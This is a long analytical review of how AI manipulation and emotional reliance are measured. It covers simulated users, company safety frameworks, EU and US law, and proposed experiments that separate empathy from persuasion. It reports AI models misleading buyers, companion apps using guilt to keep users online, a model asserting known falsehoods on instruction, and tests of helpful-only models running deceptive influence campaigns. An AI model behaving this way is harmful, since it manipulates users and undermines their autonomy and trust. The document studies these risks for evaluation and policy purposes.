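A simulated user can be persuadable in ways that people aren't. Moore and colleagues tested a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true", or "false", followed by the claim. On average, it shifted the beliefs of ordinary language models playing the user more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, the simulated user's belief hardly changed after GPT-5's arguments but moved by 89 points out of 100 after the repetition. Among six persuaders, including leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, repetition came second with one kind of simulated user and first with another.

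Moore and colleagues built an alternative that keeps track of several related beliefs and updates them with rules from probability theory. With this simulated user, mere repetition ranked last for persuasiveness. An AI judge rated how human it seemed at 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for the ordinary simulated users. But it reproduced the beliefs of particular people only slightly more accurately than the others did. The researchers also didn't test mere repetition on real people, so they are assuming, reasonably, that it would fail to persuade them. The experiments do show that changing the simulated user can change which model looks most persuasive.

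Simulation can also distort measurements of a model's propensity to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in simulated conversations than in real ones, probably because simulated participants behaved differently from real ones and the model responded to their behavior.

*CogManip* instructs its simulated users to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant targets one of their weaknesses. Yue and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between how manipulative the assistant was and how well the user resisted. The correlation is poor evidence about people, partly because the simulated users were told to waver and partly because the same judge gave both scores at the same time.

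### Rankings that change with the task

Even with perfect judges, a model's score on one test might not predict its score on another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) used fixed scoring rules instead of AI judges in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICML. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six tasks: bargaining, arguing the false side of a debate, sharing resources in a village, selling products, sitting on a selection committee and sorting someone's email.

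To compare how two tasks ranked the models, they used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two tasks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. The average over the ten pairs of tasks among the first five was 0.055, and four of the ten correlations were negative. The model that was most manipulative in the debate was the least manipulative in sales. The researchers kept the email task out of this comparison because they had added it later to test a prediction.

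With only six models, each correlation is very imprecise. A single pair would need a correlation of about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The ten pairs together make a strong common ranking unlikely, but they don't rule out a weak one.

The tasks also measure different things. The debate score depends on how far a model shifts the beliefs of AI jurors, which is efficacy. The sales score is the share of answers that are false or misleading, which is propensity. The village score is how little a model gives to a common pool, which is closer to selfishness. The correlation may therefore be low partly because researchers are using one word for several kinds of behaviour.

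The main cause of manipulation also varied by task. Instructions had the largest effect in the village and email tasks, while a penalty for false statements had the largest effect in bargaining. In the debate, sales and committee tasks, what mattered most was how hard it was to succeed honestly. For example, a model selling a defective product misled buyers more than one selling a good product. A tester who varied only the instructions would miss the main cause in four of the six tasks.

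### Would sincere comfort count?

These researchers mostly set out to measure influence, but their scoring rules also imply how they would treat comfort. For example, a user might say that their father has just died, and the chatbot might reply that it is sorry and ask what he was like.

| Measure | Who or what judges | Would the comfort count as manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, outcomes | Participants' ratings and choices | Not in itself, but any effect it had on belief or behaviour would be part of the total |
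| Akbulut and colleagues, tactics | AI judge | No, comfort isn't one of the eight tactics |
| Contro and colleagues | Seven people | Probably not, though annotators could still call the chatbot manipulative overall |
| Yue and colleagues | GPT-4o | Yes, if the assistant planned it |
| Kowal and colleagues | AI evaluator | No, and it would count as persuasion only if it seemed meant to influence the user |
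| Liu and colleagues | Three AI models | Possibly, if they saw it as an attempt to keep the user |
| Poungpeth and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No, but encouragement and affirmation count as persuasion |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Participants' ratings, compared with earlier polls | No, only changes of opinion matter |
| Moore and colleagues | Participants' ratings, and a model that labels rhetoric | No, though the model might label it an appeal to emotion |
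| Zaman and colleagues | Fixed rules | No, none of the scores depends on comfort |

Yue and colleagues' scoring rules are the most problematic. They give the judge "one extra empathetic sentence" as an example of subtle manipulation if the assistant planned it, and they warn against giving a zero lightly. Every assistant has to write down a strategy before it replies, so almost any comfort it offers could count as planned. A nurse who decides to say something kind before explaining a diagnosis has planned it too. The assistants in the test have a hidden target, and their kindness may often serve it, but the score doesn't distinguish that kindness from kindness they would have shown anyway.

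Because Akbulut and colleagues' list of eight tactics leaves out comfort, it can miss some manipulation. A companion app could delay a user's goodbye by becoming especially tender, without using guilt, fear or urgency, and none of the eight tactics would describe this.

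## How AI companies and laws divide persuasion from emotional reliance

Before releasing a model, a company has to decide which tests to run and which results would delay the release. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all treat persuasion and users' emotional wellbeing as separate problems. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States separate them in a similar way. To see how this works, suppose an adult who talks to a companion app every night types goodnight at one in the morning, and the app replies, "Please don't go. I'll be so lonely without you."

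### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists model abilities that could lead to severe harm without precautions. Google added harmful manipulation to the list in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts during its interactions with people, and severe additional harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

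If a model reached that level, the company would have to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model publicly. The company also recommends guarding such a model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It doesn't recommend stricter security, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society has other defences against it.

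The companion's plea falls far short of this threshold, because going to bed isn't a high-stakes decision and losing an hour's sleep isn't severe harm. Google DeepMind also classes manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that someone uses the model to cause harm, whereas a companion app may plead with users simply because its training rewarded long conversations. The April 2026 version of the framework added lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm from weapons, AI research and misalignment, but none for manipulation.

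The company's tests can detect manipulation too mild to reach its threshold. They build on the study by Akbulut and colleagues, whose AI judge looks for appeals to guilt and would probably flag the plea. King defines harmful manipulation as exploiting "emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities" to trick people into harmful choices. But the framework has no threshold for emotional dependence, and it leaves less severe risks to Google's other safety practices. King says the company is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence.

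### OpenAI's two decisions

OpenAI used to treat persuasion much as Google DeepMind does now. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it would handle it through its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. As a result, a high persuasion score no longer triggers safeguards under the framework.

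Critics disliked the change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz pointed out that persuasion had not even become a "research category", OpenAI's label for possible severe risks that it is still learning to measure. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators. There is a case for the change because the revised framework covers severe harms that are sudden or irreversible, and a gradual shift in opinion is usually neither sudden nor irreversible. But if the framework leaves out such shifts, that is also a reason to want a separate test of persuasion whose results affect whether a model is released.

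Six months later, OpenAI began testing for emotional reliance. An AI grader checks whether a model's replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The share of replies that followed the rules rose from 50% to 97% after an update to GPT-5 in October 2025, according to The Decoder. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard checks before release.

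The 97% describes the model's replies, so it measures propensity. It doesn't show how many users came to depend on ChatGPT, or whether the update reduced that number. Grading one reply at a time also can't detect attachment that grows over several weeks, as it did for some people in Kirk's trial.

OpenAI's test settings also reflect the division. In August 2026, OpenAI said it runs safety evaluations, including those for mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings it offers because most people use those. It tests dangerous capabilities at the highest settings to find the limit of what a model can do. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but it means the tests of emotional behaviour measure what usually happens, not how strongly a model could make someone rely on it emotionally if a developer wanted that. The same update included OpenAI's first tests specifically for users under 18.

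The plea would probably fail the emotional reliance test if ChatGPT itself wrote it. A companion app that runs on an OpenAI model is harder to judge, because the app's developer adds its own instructions and can ask for a clingy character.

### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic comes closest to combining persuasion and emotional reliance, but only in its definition of a dangerous manipulator. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes two tiers of risk. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships on its own, exploit people's trust,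 and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

The Tier 2 definition therefore includes using a relationship to influence someone, but the test mainly measures how well a model can run a social media campaign. In a simulated campaign lasting several weeks, the model tries either to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting or to inflame divisions within a country. It has to create accounts, post messages and recover when the platforms ban it. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version, with less of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, to see what the underlying model can do.

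| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters (out of 32) | Inflaming divisions (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

These are median scores from eight attempts at the highest difficulty. Mythos 5.1 scored within the Tier 2 range, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates the strongest models. The targets were also copies of Claude, so the test can't show whether a person would come to trust the model or keep a new belief afterwards. The normally trained versions refused the task. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the helpful-only version of that model was slightly less capable at this task than Mythos 5.1.

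Anthropic tests emotional support separately, and its Safeguards team leads that work. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and 94% of the time with the prompt Anthropic uses on its own website. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 7 points respectively, but much smaller than the 34-point gap. A companion app that uses Claude gets the website's protection only if its developer writes similar instructions.

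The card comes closest to measuring relationship-seeking in its tests on eating disorders. Anthropic's reviewers read conversations and noticed that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to promise it would always be available or to present itself as a confidant. They counted this as an improvement because it may encourage people to look for other support, but the card gives no score for it.

A third set of tests covers sycophancy and character. One AI model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a judge scores the results on several dozen qualities, including sycophancy, encouraging delusions, warmth, and support for the user's autonomy. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models but less warm than Mythos 5, and Anthropic counts the loss of warmth as a step backwards. The card doesn't combine these qualities and the influence campaigns in a single score.

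The plea might lower a model's score for supporting autonomy, but no part of the audit specifically covers goodbyes. Another result suggests that an app's developer could get a model to make the plea anyway. When system prompts asked Mythos 5.1 to assert something it recognised as false, it complied more often than recent Claude models, partly because it judged the request to be low-harm. "I'll be so lonely without you" could easily seem low-harm too. Anthropic's November 2026 card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, keeps the same layout, with influence campaigns and everyday safeguards in different chapters.

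### What the EU bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator has to prove several things to show a breach.

The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. That decision must cause significant harm to them or someone else, or be reasonably likely to.

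The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban allow persuasion to appeal to feelings as well as reason, provided that it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to judge for themselves. Several philosophers who write about manipulation take a similar view. The Commission also accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, for example by gaming human feedback. One of its examples is a companion app that uses human-like emotional cues to make people attached to it, encourages addictive use, and may contribute to suicidal behaviour.

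The plea probably counts as a manipulative technique, because it uses guilt to keep someone awake when the program will not be lonely. The distortion is harder to prove, because the user can see exactly what the plea is for and can close the app. In the goodbye experiments, a similar reply delayed people only briefly.

Significant harm is even harder to show. One late night doesn't qualify, but a year of lost sleep and neglected friends might, because under the Act's recitals harm can accumulate over time. The regulator would need evidence that the pleas caused the harm, and in Kirk's trial there was no measurable harm to emotional or social health after a month.

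Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. The ban requires distorted behavior and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. Loneliness isn't on the list, although it often accompanies old age or disability.

EU consumer law sets a lower bar for harm than the AI Act does. It bans aggressive commercial practices that impair people's freedom of choice, and the Commission's guidance counts continuing to use a service as one of the protected choices. A user might therefore have a stronger case under consumer law.

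The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models, which the three companies have signed. It lists harmful manipulation among the severe risks they must assess, so OpenAI still has to consider persuasion in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks it. But the code focuses mainly on influence over large populations or powerful decision-makers, which leaves out a companion chatbot's influence over a single user.

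### Rules about the relationship

Companion-chatbot laws focus on the bond between user and chatbot, regardless of what the chatbot argues for. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes some bots, such as those that only do customer service. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, it might also cover a general assistant.

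The operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It must also have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users at risk to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from them and, by default, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

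The law is easier to apply than the EU ban because these requirements don't depend on whether the chatbot gave good reasons. A regulator can check whether a reminder appeared. But requirements this simple don't prevent the plea. The adult in the example knows the companion is an AI, has said nothing about self-harm, and isn't entitled to the reminders. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed that part before the bill passed.

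New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires reminders for adults as well, at least every three hours in a long session. A reminder might weaken the plea, but the user in the example already knows they are talking to an AI.

Washington State went further in 2026 with House Bill 2225, which takes effect in January 2027. It targets manipulative ways of prolonging an emotional relationship with a minor, including simulating loneliness, guilt or distress when the user tries to leave. That description fits the plea almost exactly, but the law covers it only when the user is a minor. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a rule for users of any age that would require companion services to stop promptly when someone asks to leave.

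### Where the plea ends up

| Scheme | Does it cover the plea to an adult? |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's threshold | No, the stakes and the harm are too small |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | No, it no longer tracks persuasion |
| OpenAI's emotional reliance test | Probably, if ChatGPT writes it |
| Anthropic's influence-campaign test | No, it simulates political campaigns |
| Anthropic's behavioural audit | Perhaps, as a failure to support autonomy |
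| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Only if it distorts the user's decisions and significant harm is likely |
| California's SB 243 | No, if the user knows it is an AI and isn't at risk |
| Washington's House Bill 2225 | No, its ban on such pleas protects minors |

The cliffhanger was the most effective reply in the goodbye experiments. Even the schemes that could flag the plea may miss the cliffhanger, because a grader looking for emotional dependence could mark it as acceptable.

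A companion app can also use an existing bond to persuade. Suppose that after a year of nightly conversations, it calmly recommends a food supplement whose maker pays for the mention. A test of emotional reliance would detect nothing clingy in the recommendation. A persuasion test might measure how well the same words work on a stranger, who hasn't spent a year confiding in the app. None of these schemes measures how much that year adds to the recommendation's effect.

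## What a test that separates empathy from persuasion needs

To measure how much a year of nightly conversations adds to the persuasiveness of a chatbot's sponsored recommendation, a researcher would have to compare that recommendation with the same one from a chatbot the user has just started using. A sympathetic tone raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The conspiracy experiments did not establish how much sympathy adds to a good argument. To find out, researchers have to vary facts and sympathy separately within one experiment.

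### Four groups

The simplest design randomly assigns people to one of four chatbots, which give factual arguments or don't, and display empathy or don't. Let F be 1 if the chatbot gives facts and 0 if it doesn't, and let E do the same for displayed empathy. If Y is the change in a person's belief or behaviour, the researchers fit

Y = a + bF + cE + dFE.

Here a is the average change with neither facts nor empathy. It is rarely zero, because people who rate a belief twice often give slightly different answers. The chatbot in this group still has to write something, and a flat statement of its conclusion is probably best. b is what facts add when the tone is neutral, and c is what empathy adds when there are no facts. d is the interaction, or how much more the facts add when the chatbot is also empathetic. A negative d would mean that each adds less when the other is present, perhaps because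 sympathy makes the evidence look like a sales pitch.

Suppose that a = 1, b = 8, c = 0 and d = 4. These numbers are invented, and they give the following average falls in a false belief, in points out of 100:

| Invented results | Neutral tone | Empathetic tone |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | 1 | 1 |
| Facts | 9 | 13 |

A researcher who tested only empathy would compare the two chatbots without facts and conclude that empathy doesn't persuade anyone. Another who tested only facts, in a neutral tone, would find that they add 8 points and miss that they add 12 when the chatbot is empathetic. Ablations of the complete chatbot can also mislead. Removing its facts lowers its effect by 12 points and removing its empathy lowers it by 4, a total of 16, although the complete chatbot does only 12 points better than the bare one. Four of those 12 points require both facts and empathy, so both ablations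 count them.

The conspiracy experiments nearly fill this table. Costello and colleagues tested a complete chatbot, one with much less rapport, one without facts and, in a second study with a newer model, one that chatted about something unrelated. Putting their averages into the formula gives a d of about −3, with a margin of error of at least 5 points. Empathy could therefore have strengthened the effect of the facts a little or weakened it considerably.

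For actions such as signing a petition, the researchers also have to choose a scale for measuring the interaction before they see the results, because the choice can determine whether they find one. Suppose 10% of people sign with neither ingredient, 20% with either one alone and 36% with both. Together, the ingredients add 26 percentage points, 6 more than the sum of their separate effects. But each ingredient multiplies the odds of signing by 2.25 whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction on the odds scale.

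### Removing the warmth but not the understanding

The hardest problem is that even the coldest chatbot in the conspiracy experiments had to understand people's reasons to answer them. Suppose someone doubts the moon landing because the flag seems to wave, and a chatbot replies that the flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge. If this reply persuades as well as a warmer one, persuasion didn't require the warm tone, but it may still have required understanding the person's reason for doubt.

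Researchers can separate the two by using three levels of factual content, each with a neutral and a warm tone. For the person who mentioned the flag, the messages might be:

| Content | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | The moon landing was real. | It's natural to have questions about something this big. The moon landing was real. |
| Untailored facts | Faking it would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. | The same warm sentence, then the same fact |
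| Tailored facts | The flag had a rod along its top edge that held it out. | The same warm sentence, then the same fact |

A test can measure the persuasive effect of understanding the listener by comparing tailored with untailored facts, both in a neutral tone. It can then measure the added effect of caring language by keeping the facts tailored and comparing a warm tone with a neutral one.

The warm sentence has to be generic. "I can see why the flag bothered you" would show that the chatbot had understood the person, which would introduce tailoring into a group that is supposed to have none. Using a generic sentence makes the test less realistic, because generic sympathy is probably the least effective kind.

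Tailored facts might also be more persuasive because they are better facts. To rule this out, researchers could give each person in the untailored group a message that the model wrote for somebody else who believes the same theory. Both groups would then read messages of the same quality and length, and only the fit would differ. This is easy with single messages, which kept most of the dialogue's effect in Costello and colleagues' second study. But a reply to reasons the reader never gave may seem inattentive, which is worse than neutral. A general article about the theory would avoid that, so it would make sense to include both comparisons.

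### Whether persuasion requires a theory of mind

Researchers can also vary how well the persuader understands the listener by controlling what the persuader knows about them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this with a game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, so it overlaps with cognitive empathy. Planning theory of mind means using that understanding to choose what to say or do to change someone's mind.

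In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development, and the target may like, dislike or not care about each. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. If the persuader reveals the right two, the target should switch to the persuader's favourite, but if the persuader reveals everything, the target should choose a different proposal.

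The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in half the games, and had to ask or guess in the other half. The table shows how often human persuaders and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, succeeded.

| Target | o3, shown the target's mind | o3, not shown | People, shown | People, not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rational bot | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| People playing an assigned role | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
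| People with their own values | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

The bot answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. When o3 had to find out what the bot wanted, it did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. Against people playing a role, o3 asked even fewer questions, about 0.4 per game, and still won half the time. These players often said what they wanted without being asked and were willing to accept a proposal that suited both sides. They virtually never did worse than the bot would have done with the same information, so they weren't being fooled into bad choices.

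A model can therefore persuade people without first investigating what they think. Understanding them may still help, though. In the experiment that used people's real values, o3 succeeded far more often when it could see those values, but this comparison used only 41 games and is no longer statistically significant under looser rules about which games to count. Moore and colleagues kept just 146 of that experiment's 422 games, mostly because many targets' first choices didn't match the values they had reported. o3's failure against the bot also doesn't prove that it had no theory of mind, since it could have had trouble planning several steps ahead.

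In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbot was given participants' reasons for their beliefs, much as the persuader in some of the games was shown what the target was thinking. Researchers could withhold those reasons in half the conversations and measure how much less persuasive the chatbot becomes. But the chatbot might then ask participants for their reasons, and its questions could make it seem more caring.

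Newer models may also be better at this than o3. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan actions that lead others to hold particular beliefs, without any conversation. Its results suggest that current models can, and that they succeed more often when the plan involves no deception. *ToMAP* (2025) trains a persuader to take account of its opponent's mind and rewards it based on how far each argument shifts the opponent's attitude. If an experiment found that persuasion and theory of mind were separate in one model, it would need to be repeated with the next model.

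*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) defines persuasion in a way that leaves out empathy. It uses Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which a sender influences a rational receiver only by choosing what information to reveal. The sender's gain is v̂(μ) − v̂(μ₀), where μ₀ is the receiver's belief beforehand, μ is the belief afterwards, and v̂ measures how well the receiver's resulting choice suits the sender. The sender and receiver are both language models. DeepSeek-R1 was among the most effective senders, and reinforcement learning made a small Llama model comparable to much larger ones.

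This gives a persuasion score with no term for empathy, but empathy could still affect the score, because the senders write ordinary sentences and the receiving model may respond to their tone. Cheng and You had 45 people check the receiver's decisions in 149 conversations, and they found its changes of belief broadly reasonable. However, those people were judging a model's reactions, not being persuaded themselves.

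### Changing the tone and nothing else

An instruction that removes one feature of a chatbot's messages usually changes others. When Costello and colleagues barred their chatbot from using facts, its score for stories and analogies rose by 1.83 standard deviations. Telling it to be brief lowered its rapport score by 1.12 standard deviations and its score for facts by only 0.35, so the test of length also partly tested the effect of rapport.

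The same thing happens when the instruction is about emotion. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models, all now old, for either emotional or rational arguments and counted the types of words they used. The emotional arguments contained more words about thinking, such as those for insight and certainty, while the rational ones contained more angry words. Word counts are a poor measure of the quality of reasoning, but these show that asking a model to be emotional changes more than the amount of feeling in its argument.

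Asking a model for more empathy can also add false or unsupported statements. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash edited medical replies to make them "empathic", "high empathic" or "extreme empathic". The "extreme empathic" edits nearly doubled the amount of content. Most of the original facts remained, but the share of statements in the edited reply that were supported by the original fell by 13 percentage points. In a persuasion experiment, an "empathy" group given such replies would also receive extra claims.

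| Way of varying the tone | What else it may change | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Facts, length and stories | Count the claims and words in every version |
| Fine-tuning | Knowledge and honesty | Train another model on the same conversations with their tone unchanged |
| Steering the model's internal activity | Sycophancy and other parts of empathy | Test accuracy and agreement, and steer in random directions for comparison |
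| Rewriting a finished message | Emphasis and length | Confirm that both versions make the same claims |

Instructions are easy to add, but their side effects depend on the model. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini four prompts of increasing warmth, and its score on school mathematics fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6%. A prompt that asked for warmth only when a message was emotional kept the score within about a point of the original. Fine-tuning is harder to undo in conversation, but it can damage a model even when it doesn't change the model's tone, so it needs the extra control.

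Rewriting a finished message is probably the best place to start. A researcher can have a model write the factual argument first, add or remove the sympathy, and then check both versions before showing them to participants. This method doesn't work in a live conversation, where an empathetic remark may change what the user says next. Steering does work there, so it would suit a second experiment if the researchers can make it precise enough.

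### How cleanly steering can isolate empathy

In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to control three parts of empathy independently in three small models: acknowledging someone's feelings, interpreting their situation and asking about it. For each part, they averaged the model's internal activity separately over 100 replies that had it and 100 that lacked it, then used the difference as a steering vector.

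Each vector strengthened its own part but often weakened another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for questions raised their score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 but lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by 0.23. The vectors for these two parts were almost at right angles, which would normally suggest that they are independent. Ha and colleagues think questions may take up room in the reply that an acknowledgement would have filled. Separating two parts inside a model therefore doesn't guarantee that they will be separate in what it writes.

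They also gave the models personas, such as an empathetic person. The personas changed the empathy scores substantially, but only about 3% of the resulting change in internal activity lay along the three vectors. A prompt and a steering vector that produce the same empathy score may therefore be quite different interventions.

The effect of steering can be too small to be useful. Jisun (2026) found directions for cognitive and affective empathy in three models and strengthened each direction (*Detection ≠ Reliable Control*). Strengthening the affective direction in Qwen2.5-7B raised an automatic empathy score by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2, about a quarter of the natural gap between its replies to emotional and neutral messages. In Llama and Gemma, the gains were 8% and 4% of that gap.

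Strengthening the cognitive direction had no measurable effect, but the measure may have missed one. Jisun gave the scoring program 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but showed different degrees of understanding, and it couldn't reliably tell them apart. The test proposed here depends on that distinction, so its designers would first need a measure that can detect it.

A persuasive goal may make steering harder still. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports that steering towards empathy works less well when empathy conflicts with the model's task, as it does when a chatbot is instructed to sell something to a distressed user. Evidence on keeping the content fixed is more encouraging. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) reports that the emotion a model internally perceived in a text could be changed while preserving the text's meaning,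 especially for basic emotions.

### Whether people notice, and what their answers can show

The formula's E is the empathy the researchers tell the chatbot to display, which readers may not perceive. Jisun asked six volunteers to compare pairs of replies that were supposed to differ clearly in warmth. They chose the intended reply in 23 of 42 comparisons, close to chance, so they couldn't judge whether steering had made a difference. A persuasion test should first show that ordinary readers notice the difference in tone. Otherwise, a finding that empathy has no effect may only mean that readers didn't notice the empathy.

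Readers may also perceive understanding that isn't there. In Kirk's trial, a warmer manner made people feel about 10 points more understood on a 100-point scale. Tailored facts could produce the same feeling without warmth, since people may feel understood when someone answers the point they made. Asking "Did you feel understood?" therefore can't show whether tone or tailoring was responsible.

Using such answers in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, can give misleading results. If the warm chatbot persuades more people and also makes them feel more understood, researchers might attribute the extra persuasion to that feeling. But they assigned only the tone at random, so the feeling could be a result of the persuasion. People who have just changed their minds may decide afterwards that the chatbot understood them.

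Costello and colleagues' mediation analysis attributes a loss of 11.1 points to the reduced use of facts and evidence in the chatbot without facts. The whole difference between that chatbot and the baseline was only about 7 points, so other effects in the statistical model must offset part of the loss. The analysis can't reliably divide the loss among facts, sources and arguments, and the researchers recommend varying such features separately in future experiments.

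### Whether the abilities are separate inside a model

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, have found signs there of persuasion, emotion and beliefs about the user. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to detect whether a listener had been persuaded, identify whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility, and estimate the listener's personality.

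Three probes can each work without detecting three separate mechanisms. In one conversation, the persuasion probe's estimate correctly dropped sharply when a person refused to donate, but it rose again when the speakers said goodbye and wished each other a nice day. The probe was partly detecting pleasantness, which a test that separates empathy from persuasion has to rule out. The probed model, Llama-3.2-3B, was also only reading conversations that others had written, so the results show what it could recognise in them but not what it would use to persuade someone.

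The emotion patterns that Anthropic found in Claude need similar care. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. An active pattern for sadness might therefore mean that the model has recognised the user's sadness, or that it is about to write something sad. An experimenter who strengthened the pattern could be changing the model's understanding, its tone or both.

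A model's beliefs about the user may be easier to isolate. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a method for reading and rewriting those beliefs. In principle, researchers could use it to give a chatbot false beliefs about the user without changing its tone, then measure how much less persuasive it became.

Whether two tendencies share a mechanism can also depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares agreement with users' factual errors to agreement with their opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the two steering vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, and either one controlled both behaviours about equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion vector could change agreement with opinions by 59 percentage points, while the factual vector changed it by only 19. Persuasion and empathy might likewise share a mechanism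 in one model and be fairly separate in another.

None of these studies strengthens empathy inside a model and measures whether people become easier to persuade. A full test would do this and also strengthen a direction for persuasion in the same model to check whether its displayed empathy changed.

### How many people the test needs

Interactions are expensive to detect because the estimate combines the random error of four groups. If σ is the standard deviation of people's changes in belief, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size d at the usual 5% significance level needs about

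n = 4σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each group. The margins of error in Costello and colleagues' first study imply that σ is about 21 points.

| Interaction (points) | People per group | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 380 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 860 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 1,540 | 6,100 |
| 2 | 3,460 | 13,800 |

An ordinary comparison of two groups could detect a 4-point difference with about 860 people in total, a quarter as many as the interaction requires. The interaction may need somewhat fewer people than estimated, because ratings varied less when the chatbot used no facts. The version with untailored facts has six groups, so it would need about 5,200 people to detect a 4-point interaction. Costello and colleagues started with 3,988 people in their first study but could analyse only 1,290, mainly because many of the others didn't describe a conspiracy theory they believed. At that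 rate, getting 3,500 usable participants would mean recruiting nearly 11,000 people.

Experiments of this size are feasible, since the largest study of political persuasion had almost 77,000 participants. But the 4-point interaction in the invented example is a generous assumption, because it means that empathy makes facts 50% more effective. If a test of 3,500 people found no interaction, the margin of error would still be about 2.8 points either way, so empathy might be making the facts a third more persuasive without the test detecting it.
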